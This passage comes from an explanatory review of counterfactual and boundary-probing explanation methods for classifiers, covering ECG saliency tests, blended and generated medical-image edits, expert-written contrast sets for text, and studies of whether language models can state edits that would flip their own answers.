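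Low agreement does not prove that the maps are wrong, because two networks can reach the same accuracy by different means, and faithful maps would show the difference. The researchers therefore also replaced the learned weights of one atrial fibrillation classifier with random numbers, layer by layer. A faithful map should lose all likeness to the original once all the weights are random. Most methods passed this test, but the maps from SmoothGrad and two others still somewhat resembled the originals after every layer had been randomized. Part of SmoothGrad's consistency may therefore come from the shape of the ECG itself, which does not depend on the network.

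Yet SmoothGrad did best in another test. The researchers distorted the 30% of readings that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in AUROC. It fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing, when they used SmoothGrad's rankings, but only to 0.92 when they used those from GradCAM, another widely used method. So whether a method is reliable depends on what it is used for, and anyone who publishes a single heat map should explain why they chose that method.

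Arends and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals may give clinicians better insight, and they prefer an explanation that shows the effect of a shorter PR interval to one that only marks a region. Their experiments did not include counterfactuals, so they have not tested this preference. Generated edits might vary just as much from one retrained classifier to the next. A simple test would be to train ten classifiers that differ only in their starting values, lengthen the PR interval in the same recordings, and compare the interval lengths, in milliseconds, at which each classifier's diagnosis changes.

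## Medical images: changing a scan step by step until the label changes

An ECG criterion such as the PR interval gives an experimenter one number to change. Most diagnoses from scans have no such number, because radiologists recognise a brain tumour, for example, by its brightness, outline and position together. Some researchers therefore gradually blend the scan with one from another class, pixel by pixel. This needs no second network, but the images midway through the blend don't look like any real patient's scan. Others gradually change a compressed code of the scan and rebuild the image from it, as GCX does with ECGs. These images look more natural, but the network that rebuilds them can influence the result.

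### Blending two scans

Byfield, Poulett and colleagues (2023), in *MedISure*, proposed mixup boundary analysis as a safety test for hospital classifiers. Most of them worked for NHS England, and they took the idea from software testing, where faults often occur at the values that switch a program from one behaviour to another. Each blend lies on the straight edit path from a scan without a tumour, $x_2$, to one with a tumour, $x_1$:

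$$x(a) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2,$$

where $a$ is the tumour scan's share. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the tumour scan and 100 in the other has a brightness of 130 at $a = 0.3$. The analysis then runs as follows:

1. Pair every tumour scan in the test set with every tumour-free scan. With 21 and 17 scans, this gives 357 pairs.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 60 equal bins and make one blend per bin for each pair, with a random $a$ inside the bin. This gives 21,420 blends.
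3. Classify every blend. Where the label changes between two neighbours, record the midpoint as a boundary point.
4. Plot the boundary points as a histogram, and plot the number of wrong labels at each $a$ as a second histogram.

The 60 queries locate each label change to within about 0.017 and catch most of the repeated crossings that a binary search can miss. The analysis needs only the classifier's labels, so an outside assessor can run it without access to the network or its scores.

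Byfield and colleagues expect the boundary histogram of a good classifier to peak at 0.5, because a small disturbance is least likely to change either scan's label when the boundary is halfway between them. A peak to the left of 0.5 means that less than half of the tumour scan is enough for the label "tumour", so the classifier leans towards that label.

Byfield and colleagues tested two brain tumour classifiers. The first was 97% accurate, and its boundary points peaked slightly to the left of 0.5, from which they conclude that it tends to report tumours that are not there. The second was 71% accurate, with an average boundary near 0.3. They conclude that it is biased towards "no tumour" because the boundary lies closer to the tumour-free scans. This looks like a mistake, because a boundary close to the tumour-free end leaves less of the path for the label "no tumour". By the reasoning they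 applied to the first classifier, the second leans even more strongly towards "tumour". Unless the axis runs the other way in the second chart, a hospital that acted on their conclusion would adjust the cutoff in the wrong direction.

A breast cancer classifier with three classes (benign, malignant and normal) gave a more useful result. For pairs that included a normal image, the average boundary was near 0.5, but there were also spikes where the normal image made up 80% to 100% of the blend. Some "normal" labels therefore changed when the other image made up 20% of the blend or less, which the average alone would not have shown.

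### Does the boundary belong halfway?

The error histogram can't test the halfway assumption because it already relies on that assumption. Counting errors requires a correct label for every blend, which Byfield and colleagues do not define. Their description of the errors implies that a blend takes the label of the scan with the larger share. Under that rule, a pair that flips at 0.3 produces errors from 0.3 to 0.5, and a pair that flips at 0.6 produces errors from 0.5 to 0.6. Every early or late flip adds errors next to 0.5, so the histogram will peak there for almost any classifier, which explains the 97% model's peak.

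An expert's boundary could lie somewhere other than $a = 0.5$, the flip point that counts as ideal in the analysis. Suppose a tumour is 100 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and a radiologist can see a difference of 20 levels. In a blend with an evenly grey healthy scan, the tumour becomes visible at $a = 0.2$, and a radiologist who sees it will call it a tumour even if it is faint. A classifier that flips at 0.5 would therefore miss a visible tumour between 0.2 and 0.5. A tumour with a contrast of only 40 levels becomes visible at 0.5, so the right flip point differs from pair to pair.

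A radiologist might also refuse to label a picture of two overlapping heads. Byfield and colleagues accept that blends differ from real test images, but defend using them with a two-dimensional map of the network's internal representation, in which the blends fill the gap between the two classes. This is weak support, because a network's internal values change gradually when its input does, so almost any gradual path between the classes would fill the gap, even if the images along it were unnatural.

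The robustness argument also has problems. We can't infer how far away the boundary is in other directions from equal distances along one path, as the attack on ECGs showed. Missing a tumour is also usually worse than a false alarm, so the best boundary is closer to the tumour-free end. The halfway rule would make more sense for a network trained on blended scans with labels blended in the same proportions, as in mixup, the training technique the analysis is named after. But the only altered training images that Byfield and colleagues describe are flipped and rotated copies.

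Mixup boundary analysis is better suited to comparisons. An assessor could compare the flip points of two classifiers on the same pairs, or of one classifier on two groups of patients, without assuming that any flip point should be 0.5. That would need more scans than the 38 in this test set, because each tumour-free scan appears in 21 pairs and a single odd one can create a bump in the histogram.

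### Latent shift

The second kind of path uses an autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, and its decoder $D$ rebuilds an image $D(z)$ from that code. *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (Cohen, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) used a code of 4,608 numbers for chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, or about one number for every 11 pixels.

Let $f$ be the classifier's score for a finding, such as an enlarged heart. If the code changes by a small amount $v$, the score becomes approximately

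$$f(D(z+v)) \approx f(D(z)) + v \cdot g, \qquad g = \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}.$$

The list $g$ gives the rate at which the score rises with each number in the code. Among all changes of the same length, the one that points in the direction of $g$ raises the score most. Latent shift therefore moves the code in that direction:

$$z' = z + s\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},$$

and shows the image $D(z')$. For a small step size $s$, the score rises by about $s\lVert g\rVert^2$. A negative $s$ lowers the score and weakens the finding. Cohen and colleagues compute $g$ once and then follow a straight line through the space of codes, whereas the ECG search in GCX recalculates the direction at every step.

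An invented X-ray with three pixels shows how latent shift differs from an adversarial attack. Pixels $p_1$ and $p_2$ lie on the edges of the heart, and $p_3$ is a speck beside it. The classifier's score is $p_1 + p_2 + 5p_3$. The decoder turns a single number $z$ into the image $(z, z, 0)$. An attack that edits the pixels directly would mostly change the speck, which has the largest weight. In latent shift, the gradient of the score with respect to $z$ is $g = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2$, so a step of $s = 0.1$ raises $z$ and both heart pixels by 0.2 and the score by 0.4. The speck doesn't change because the decoder sets $p_3$ to 0 for every $z$.

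To make the animation, Cohen and colleagues repeat this for a range of step sizes and join the images into a short looping video. When the finding is an enlarged heart, the heart grows and shrinks in the video. They choose the range so that the prediction falls by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other, because they found that removing a finding showed it more clearly than exaggerating it. A heat map next to the video shows each pixel's largest change from the unedited reconstruction $D(E(x))$, so errors in reconstructing the X-ray do not count as edits.

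The animation might not include a flip point. A score of 0.9 that falls by 30% is still above 0.6, and the label changes only at 0.5. The viewer can see which features the score depends on, but an experimenter who wants to find the flip point has to keep changing the scan until the score crosses the cutoff.

The size of the code also affects the edits. With a large code, the edits became scattered spots that had little to do with the disease. Edits made with a smaller code changed the size of the heart, but if the code was too small, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose the code size partly by eye.

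### Training a generator to reach a requested score

The code can also be used to find a small edit that changes the label. In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) adjust the code until the label switches. Much as in Freiesleben's formula, they try to reduce the sum of the new image's distance from the original and a penalty for any label other than the target.

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, instead train a generator to produce an image with any score the user requests. They divide the range of scores into equal bands. With ten bands, the generator can turn one X-ray into ten versions, from a score of 0–0.1 to a score of 0.9–1. Three penalties guide the training:

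- a second network can tell the generated images from real ones
- the classifier's score for the generated image misses the requested score
- the image does not return to the original when the user requests the original score again.

If the original score is $f(x)$ and the user asks for a change of $\delta$, the second penalty pushes the edited image's score $f(x_\delta)$ towards $f(x) + \delta$. Latent shift has no such target, so its user has to find the right step size by trial and error. But latent shift works with any existing classifier and autoencoder that gradients can pass through, while progressive exaggeration needs a new generator for every classifier.

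Singla and colleagues tested their generator on a classifier for enlarged hearts, a good choice because a program can measure heart size. The average heart grew as the requested score rose. When they edited X-rays of enlarged hearts to look healthy, the new hearts did not differ significantly in size from real healthy hearts. The artificially enlarged hearts did differ in size from real enlarged hearts (p < 0.01), although the paper treats both comparisons as a success. The edits therefore change the right feature, but the amount of change is less reliable.

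### Two radiologists and 240 chest X-rays

An explanation should help a doctor notice when a classifier is wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested this with two radiologists, who had 2 and 12 years of experience. One of them, judging by the initials, was a co-author. The radiologists reviewed 240 X-rays, 40 for each of six findings. The classifier had reported the finding in every X-ray, but half of these reports were false positives.

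The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three conventional heat maps and once with the latent-shift animation and its heat map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5 and said whether the classifier was using the correct feature. A helpful explanation would raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in false ones.

| | Change in confidence with the animation | p-value |
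|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | +0.15 (± 0.95) | 0.01 |
| False positives | +0.04 (± 1.06) | 0.57 |

Confidence in correct predictions rose slightly. Cohen and colleagues had expected confidence in false positives to fall, but it did not. They say this raises concerns about overconfidence, though some of the official labels may have been wrong.

The gap between the two groups, which is what matters to a doctor who has to tell them apart, grew by only 0.11 points. The paper reports no significance test for this increase. If each average comes from 240 pairs of ratings (120 X-rays and two readers) and the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so chance could easily explain the increase. The study also had no condition without an explanation, and the readers could tell which method they were using.

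The radiologists' comments were more favourable than their ratings. Both preferred the animation, and one called it more intuitive. That reader also noticed that the classifier often seemed to use the edges of an abnormality, or everything except the abnormality. In two patients, it had correctly predicted a mass while missing large masses in the image. The other reader was sure that it sometimes predicted pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, "just because there is a chest tube". Doctors insert such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the tube would be a shortcut. The heat maps are consistent with this suspicion. For pneumothorax, no method's heat maps overlapped by more than 3% on average with the area that experts had marked, although the classifier was reasonably accurate (AUROC 0.78).

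*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same experiment again, so it does not count as a replication, but it adds results for individual findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 in correct predictions and fell by 0.15 in false ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These were the best two of six findings, and each figure comes from only 20 X-rays, so they justify little more than a larger study. One example shows how the animation could help. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small device under the skin for giving drugs, for a mass, and the animation made the mistake obvious by shrinking the port.

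### Retinal edits that specialists took for real

Other researchers have asked specialists to judge the edited images. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), hospital radiologists assessed whether edits to chest X-rays were clinically relevant. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues ran a larger test in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (2025). They edited photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, where diabetes can cause small bleeds and fatty deposits.

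The generator is a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. To edit a photograph, the program adds noise to it, but not enough to erase it, and then removes the noise. At every step, the diffusion model moves the image towards a realistic one, the classifier moves it towards the target label, and a distance penalty keeps it close to the original.

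In the realism test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time and had up to 20 seconds to pick out the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With an older editing method that used no generator, ophthalmologists found the edited photograph 90.4% of the time.

An edited photograph may look realistic without showing the disease, so in a second test five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or diseased without knowing which were edited. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones correctly, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.6). A grade for an edited photograph counted as correct if it matched the target label, so the specialists mostly agreed that the diagnosis had changed.

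This is good evidence about the images at the end of the path, but not about those near the boundary. In the published examples, the classifier assigned the new label at least 98% confidence, so the edits had gone well past the point where the label changed. Ilanchezian and colleagues also graded only edits that more than five participants had taken for real in the first test, which favours the method. Comparing the classifier's boundary with the experts' would require specialists to grade photographs from just before and just after the label changes.

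The study gives another reason not to expect a boundary halfway along a path. With a strong distance penalty, 4.1% of the edits from healthy to diseased failed to change the label, compared with 27% of those from diseased to healthy. A few new bleeds can make an eye diseased, but nearly all the damage must disappear before the eye is healthy.

Results were worse for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of the scans edited to look normal. The edits filled the cavities left by disease but did not return the swollen retina to its normal thickness.

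### What the generator hides and adds

The OCT result is ambiguous in the same way as the missing signs of high potassium in the ECG edits. The classifier may ignore thickness and rely on texture, or the diffusion model may be unable to change the thickness. Ilanchezian and colleagues consider both explanations. The edit alone cannot distinguish between them, because it depends on both the classifier and the generator. This ambiguity is the main objection to every method that rebuilds the image.

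A decoder can leave out a feature that the classifier uses. In the three-pixel example, the decoder left the speck blank whether it was meaningless noise or the tip of a chest tube. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect by passing unedited X-rays through the autoencoder and scoring them again. The score fell by an average of 0.12 on X-rays with the finding and 0.04 on those without it. For enlarged hearts, one classifier's average score on X-rays with the condition fell from 0.53 to 0.40, crossing the 0.5 cutoff, so many of those labels must have changed before the edit began. Singla and colleagues' generator preserved the size and shape of the lungs but did not reliably preserve the collar bones and breast tissue.

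A generator can also add features that the classifier does not use, if they tend to accompany the requested change in the generator's training data. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which four existing methods added fluid to an X-ray and also changed the age or race that other networks predicted from it.

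When the ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model alone, the edits that changed retinal images from healthy to diseased were hardly visible, much like adversarial examples. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, which was less accurate but trained to resist attacks, and limited its influence to directions close to those of the ordinary one. The edits then showed clear, realistic lesions. But if an almost invisible edit would have changed the ordinary classifier's label, the realistic edits make that classifier look better than it is. This is a problem for auditing the classifier, but not for teaching students, which is one of the uses the study proposes.

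The best reply to the objection is to keep the generator fixed and change the classifier. Joshi and colleagues did this with photographs of faces and two classifiers for hair colour. One was trained on all the black-haired and blond people in a dataset. The other was trained only on black-haired men and blond women, so it could use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. Edits that changed the hair-colour label also changed the apparent gender in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. The generator alone cannot explain this increase, because it was the same for both classifiers. But it could explain some of the 17%, so a change of gender in a single edit is weak evidence that the classifier relies on gender.

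Singla and colleagues ran a similar test with smiling faces and also found that gender changed more often for the biased classifier. Their comparison is weaker because each classifier had its own generator, and they acknowledge that a generator trained on biased data would reproduce the bias.

If the decoder cannot draw a chest tube, the tube will be missing from the edits for every classifier, so comparing classifiers does not solve the problem of hidden features. At a minimum, an experimenter can score each reconstruction before editing it and discard any image whose score already differs substantially from the original scan's.

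### Editing only part of the scan

A more radical answer is to do without a generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that the usual methods explain one opaque network with another. Their method edits a small patch of the original scan and leaves the rest alone:

1. For each scan that the classifier labels as diseased, cover different parts and find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. A stricter version also requires that the label changes when those pixels are covered.
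2. Take a scan that the classifier labels as healthy and find the most similar diseased scan.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the position of the pixels found in the diseased one.
4. Move the brightness values inside the rectangle step by step towards those found in the diseased scan, and query the classifier after each step.
5. If the label does not change, try a larger rectangle.

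Kelly and colleagues compared this with a diffusion model and a generator like the one Singla and colleagues use. They limited how different an edited image could look from its original, using a measure designed to match human judgement. On magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans, the stricter version changed the label in 85% of cases within a limit of 0.25. On photographs of skin lesions, it changed the label in 67% of cases within a limit of 0.48. The other methods changed more labels on the skin photographs when the limit was looser, but often by replacing much of the image.

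The first generator did very badly on the brain scans. By two simple measures of pixel difference, every edited scan differed more from its original than 99% of the pairs of scans in the dataset differed from each other. The edited scans also looked much more alike than the originals did. Kelly and colleagues used the default training settings for both competing methods, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But one could not learn much about a particular patient's scan from edits like these.

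Edits made without a generator can still be medically meaningless. The method copies the brightness values of a tumour but not their arrangement, so the result can be a bright patch that no radiologist would call a tumour. In the earlier table's terms, such an edit is an adversarial example. Kelly and colleagues accept such edits because they want to audit the classifier, and a classifier that labels a bright patch as a tumour has a fault worth knowing about. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the edits useful. Their published procedure also smooths the patch after the last query, so users should run the classifier again on the smoothed image.

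Min and colleagues keep the generator but restrict where it can act. Their model edits chest X-rays according to written instructions, such as adding a small amount of fluid on the left side. It identifies the pixels the instruction affects, combines them with regions that radiologists have marked for that finding, and leaves everything outside the combined area unchanged. The restriction raised a score for how well the edits preserved the patient's race from 96.2 to 97.7, and one for age from 82.0 to 82.8. Older methods scored no more than 80.3 and 64.4, so most of the improvement over them came from the model and its training data rather than the restriction.

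No classifier guides these edits, so they do not explain a classifier by themselves, but they could serve as test inputs. An experimenter could edit the same X-ray to show a small and then a moderate amount of fluid, and note when a classifier changes its label, much as with the PR interval.

An audit that edits only the diseased region can miss shortcuts, which often lie elsewhere. For example, edits confined to the lung could not show that the classifier relies on a tube outside the marked area. The method of Kelly and colleagues lets the user choose the region, so an auditor who suspects the tube can edit it directly. The auditor would take X-rays that show both a tube and a collapsed lung, paint over the tube and run the classifier again. As a control, the auditor would paint over an equally large area elsewhere in the same X-rays. If the score falls much further with the tube painted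 over than with the control area painted over, the classifier relies on the tube, since the lung is still collapsed in both cases.

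## Text classifiers: small edits written by experts and by the model itself

An experimenter can lengthen a PR interval by 10 ms or brighten a tumour by 1%, but cannot edit text in such small steps. No sentence lies 30% of the way from "the film is dull" to "the film is gripping", and switching to a milder word such as "watchable" is still an abrupt change. A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, and a program could blend the lists for "dull" and "gripping", but the blend would match no word, so nobody could give it a correct label. People who want a readable result therefore replace, add or delete whole words.

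An edit path through text is a series of separate sentences, and the point where the label flips depends on the order of the edits. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is dull and the acting is weak" a score of −3, and any score above 0 means "positive". Replacing "dull" with "gripping" adds 4, and replacing "weak" with "solid" adds 1. If the experimenter replaces "dull" first, the score rises to +1 and the label flips after one edit. If the experimenter replaces "weak" first, the score rises only to −2 and the label flips after the second edit, although both paths connect the same two reviews.

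The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while replacing ten words with synonyms may not change its correct label. Gardner and colleagues therefore let experts judge what counts as a small edit in their contrast sets, rather than using a distance formula.

### How experts build a contrast set

Contrast sets are a response to gaps in test data. One well-known dataset, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs with the label "implies", though they often appear in contradictions. A classifier can use these words as a shortcut without losing marks on the test. Gardner and colleagues propose to fill such gaps around individual test examples:

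1. Draw originals from an existing test set.
2. List the abilities that the dataset should test, such as working out the order of events.
3. Have an expert, preferably one of the dataset's creators, make small edits to each original that exercise those abilities and usually change the correct label.
4. Run the classifier on the originals and the edits.

Replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. Nearly everything else stays the same, including any wording habits that a classifier might exploit. The experts do not run a classifier while they write, because seeing its outputs would bias their edits towards that model's faults. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 needs roughly 17 to 50 hours.

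The consistency score counts a group only if the classifier labels every member correctly, including the original. Here is an invented set of three groups:

| Group | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Whole group right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | right | wrong | no |

Accuracy is 3/3, or 100%, on the originals and 7/9, or 78%, on the edits. Consistency is 1/3, or 33%.

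Consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. If every edit in a set of pairs reverses a yes-or-no label, a classifier that ignores the edits and returns the same label for both members of each pair gets half the examples right, but its consistency is zero. Consistency also falls as groups get larger. A classifier with an independent 90% chance of classifying each example correctly will get every example right in 81% of groups of two but only 66% of groups of four.

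### Ten datasets in 2020

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one classifier on each. The classifiers were among the best of their time. Most used networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned general patterns of language from large collections of text before training on the task.

| Dataset and task | Original score | Score on edits | Fall | Consistency |
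|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 78.8 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 9.9 | 40.6 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| Quoref: questions that turn on whom a pronoun refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
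| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 15.3 | 30.1 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 18.7 | 17.3 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |

All figures are percentages, but the rows are not directly comparable, because the classifiers, the scoring rules and the sizes of the groups differ.

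The row for UD English comes from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase after "talks" describes the talks. If the ending changes to "with great urgency", the phrase describes the demanding. The parser got both versions right in 26 of 150 pairs. Since it got 97 originals and 69 edits right, it got exactly one version right in 114 pairs. The phrase can reasonably describe only two words in such a sentence, so in those 114 pairs, about three quarters of the total, the parser apparently linked it to the same word in both versions. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test would have found this fault.

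The edited examples might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers took the test on four of the datasets, excluding anyone who had written the examples. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews, 1.2 on arguments and 3.0 on ROPES, far less than the classifiers' scores did. On Quoref they fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the classifier's 15.1, so harder questions probably explain a good part of that drop.

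### Language models in 2025 and 2026

These figures all come from older systems. Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, now do many of the same tasks without special training. *LAMP* (2025) reports 96% accuracy on IMDb reviews for both GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral Large, compared with BERT's 93.8%. But that is accuracy on unedited reviews, the measure that contrast sets were meant to correct. Testing a new model on the 2020 contrast sets would not reliably show whether it handles edited text better, because the sets have been public for six years and the answers may have been in its training data.

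Newer tests therefore use newly written edits. *NumPert* (2025) makes true claims false by changing their numbers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes tests that rewrite a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct, then check whether the model picks it. *FLUKE* (2025) tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on inputs with small linguistic changes, some of which change the correct label.

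For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five logical questions each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but scored only 60.3% for consistency across reformulations, so a 2026 model can still be much more accurate than consistent. But most of the reformulations, such as double negation and the passive voice, keep the meaning of the question. The gap is therefore mainly evidence of oversensitivity to wording, whereas the 2020 parser failed to respond to edits. GPT-5.4-mini is also one of the smaller models of its generation, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

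In 2020 Gardner and colleagues argued against automatic edits that change the correct label, because a program making them would already need to be able to do the task. Language models now can, at least for simple tasks. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 3,000 edited SNLI pairs, and people checked a tenth of them. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), however, classifiers often did better on contrast sets from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini than on the original test, which suggests that these edits were too easy. For example, if a language model turns a bad review into a good one by making every sentence effusive, even a crude classifier will label it correctly.

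### What a pass proves, and who picks the edits

Suppose 100 sentences lie near an original, and an expert writes three of them. If the expert's labels are right, a classifier that gets any of the three wrong disagrees with the correct boundary near that original, but one that gets all three right may still be wrong about some of the other 97. Adding an edit to a group can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. Consistency is therefore an upper limit on the share of originals for which the classifier gets every nearby sentence right. For BERT and these film reviews, that share is at most 77.8% and could be much lower.

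Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets, like other tests, have only "negative predictive power". They still prefer the contrast-set score, as an upper limit, to ordinary accuracy, which shortcuts can inflate. The upper-limit argument holds for consistency but not for accuracy on the edits, which may be lower than the average over all 100 nearby sentences if experts tend to write difficult edits.

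One objection to this method is that the results depend on which edits the experts choose. In a sample of 100 edited DROP questions, the classifier scored 67.5 when the edit added a step of reasoning, 53.2 when it reversed part of the question (changing "shortest" to "longest", for example) and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Experts who mostly reordered events would have given the same classifier a much lower score than experts who mostly added reasoning steps. Gardner and colleagues do not expect even experts to find every gap by intuition. They recommend listing the abilities to be tested in advance and writing the edits before a dataset is released, when nobody yet has a model to favour, although they had to add their own ten sets of edits after release.

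I think the objection is right about the totals. A consistency of 40% is meaningful only in relation to the edits used to measure it, and scores on contrast sets written by different experts can't be used to rank two classifiers. But the objection doesn't apply to individual failures, because a classifier that puts two events in the wrong order after "before" replaces "once" has made a mistake no matter who chose the sentence.

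The size of the edits is another weakness. One IMDb edit changes the premise from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious", and also rewrites the verdict on the film. An edit this large lands well beyond the boundary, so it shows that a classifier can tell a good review from a bad one with similar wording, but not how much praise it takes to change the label.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

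A language model can write as well as classify, so a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. The model's reply is called a self-generated counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a model that classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have made it classify him as low risk, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would have.

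Anyone can check the reply by giving the model the edited case in a fresh conversation, since the old one contains both the first answer and the request to change it. The check doesn't require a correct label, because the claim is only about the model's own behaviour. An edit can therefore succeed even when the boundary it crosses is in the wrong place. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which a model accepts that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. Changing "animal" to "cat" makes the model answer no. The edit counts as a success, although the correct answer was no both times.

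Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the check on seven openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used six datasets and told each model which new answer to aim for. These are the results for one of the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, after a plain request for an edited text:

| Task | Edit gave the target answer in a fresh conversation | Same check with the earlier conversation visible |
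|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as a loan | 90% | 77% |
| Income above $50,000, from census details | 67% | 99% |
| Mood of financial tweets | 88% | 71% |
| Film-review sentences | 94% | 86% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 87% | 69% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% |

In mathematics, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time in a fresh conversation after the plain request. The researchers also tried a two-step request, in which the model first named the parts of the problem behind its answer and then changed only those. This raised the success rate of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model to more than 70%, but no other model exceeded 10%. Mathematics is stricter than the other tasks because the edited problem must lead to one particular number. In one example, Llama had to change the answer to a problem about a box of sweets to 25. It raised the starting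 weight from 2 to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and it answered 26 when given the new problem in a fresh conversation. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

After the plain request, the same Mistral model never hit its target number in a fresh conversation, but did so 86% of the time when the earlier conversation was in its context. This is probably because the earlier conversation contains the target, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. Repetition can't fully explain the effect of including the earlier conversation, since doing so lowered Llama's success rate on four of the six tasks. Whatever the cause, a user who asks "And what would you say now?" in the same chat is not testing the explanation.

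Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured the size of each edit by comparing the edited text with the original. On the decisions about people, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model changed 14% of the text in its successful edits and Llama changed 30%, with similar success rates. But we can't tell whether either model changed more text than necessary without knowing the smallest edit that would have worked.

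### Measuring the overshoot

Nobody can try every possible edit to free text, so Mayne and colleagues used three artificial tasks with a limited number of possible inputs. In one, a model judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each feature had a limited set of values, which gave 1,600 possible houses. The other two tasks were to predict income from age and education (1,920 people) and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients). A template turned each case into sentences.

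The researchers asked each model about every case, which revealed its whole decision boundary. They could then look up the closest case with the opposite answer and compute

$$\text{excess distance} = d(\text{original}, \text{model's edit}) - d(\text{original}, \text{closest case that flips}).$$

The distance $d$ is the average change across features, with each change divided by that feature's range, so it runs from 0 to 1. For example, a house might have 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the smallest change that flips the answer might be an extra 1,500 square feet. Floor area ranges over 9,500 square feet, so that change has a distance of (1,500/9,500)/4, or about 0.04. If the model's edit instead produces the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.60.

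Mayne and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the models' edits nearly always changed the answer but were larger than necessary. Every one of o3's edits changed its answer when the researchers checked in a fresh conversation. Its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50, or half the width of the dataset, for heart disease. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

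When the prompt asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models often made edits that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time, though its successful edits had an excess of only 0.01 to 0.02. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any task.

Those tiny excess distances make the models look better than they are, because the average leaves out failed edits. A very small edit changes the answer only when the original already lies close to the boundary. The 0.01 therefore comes mainly from houses that were already close to it, whereas the 0.42 for ordinary house-price edits includes every house. The fall in the success rate is better evidence of a trade-off between changing the answer and keeping the edit small.

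### Why a large edit is no sign of knowledge

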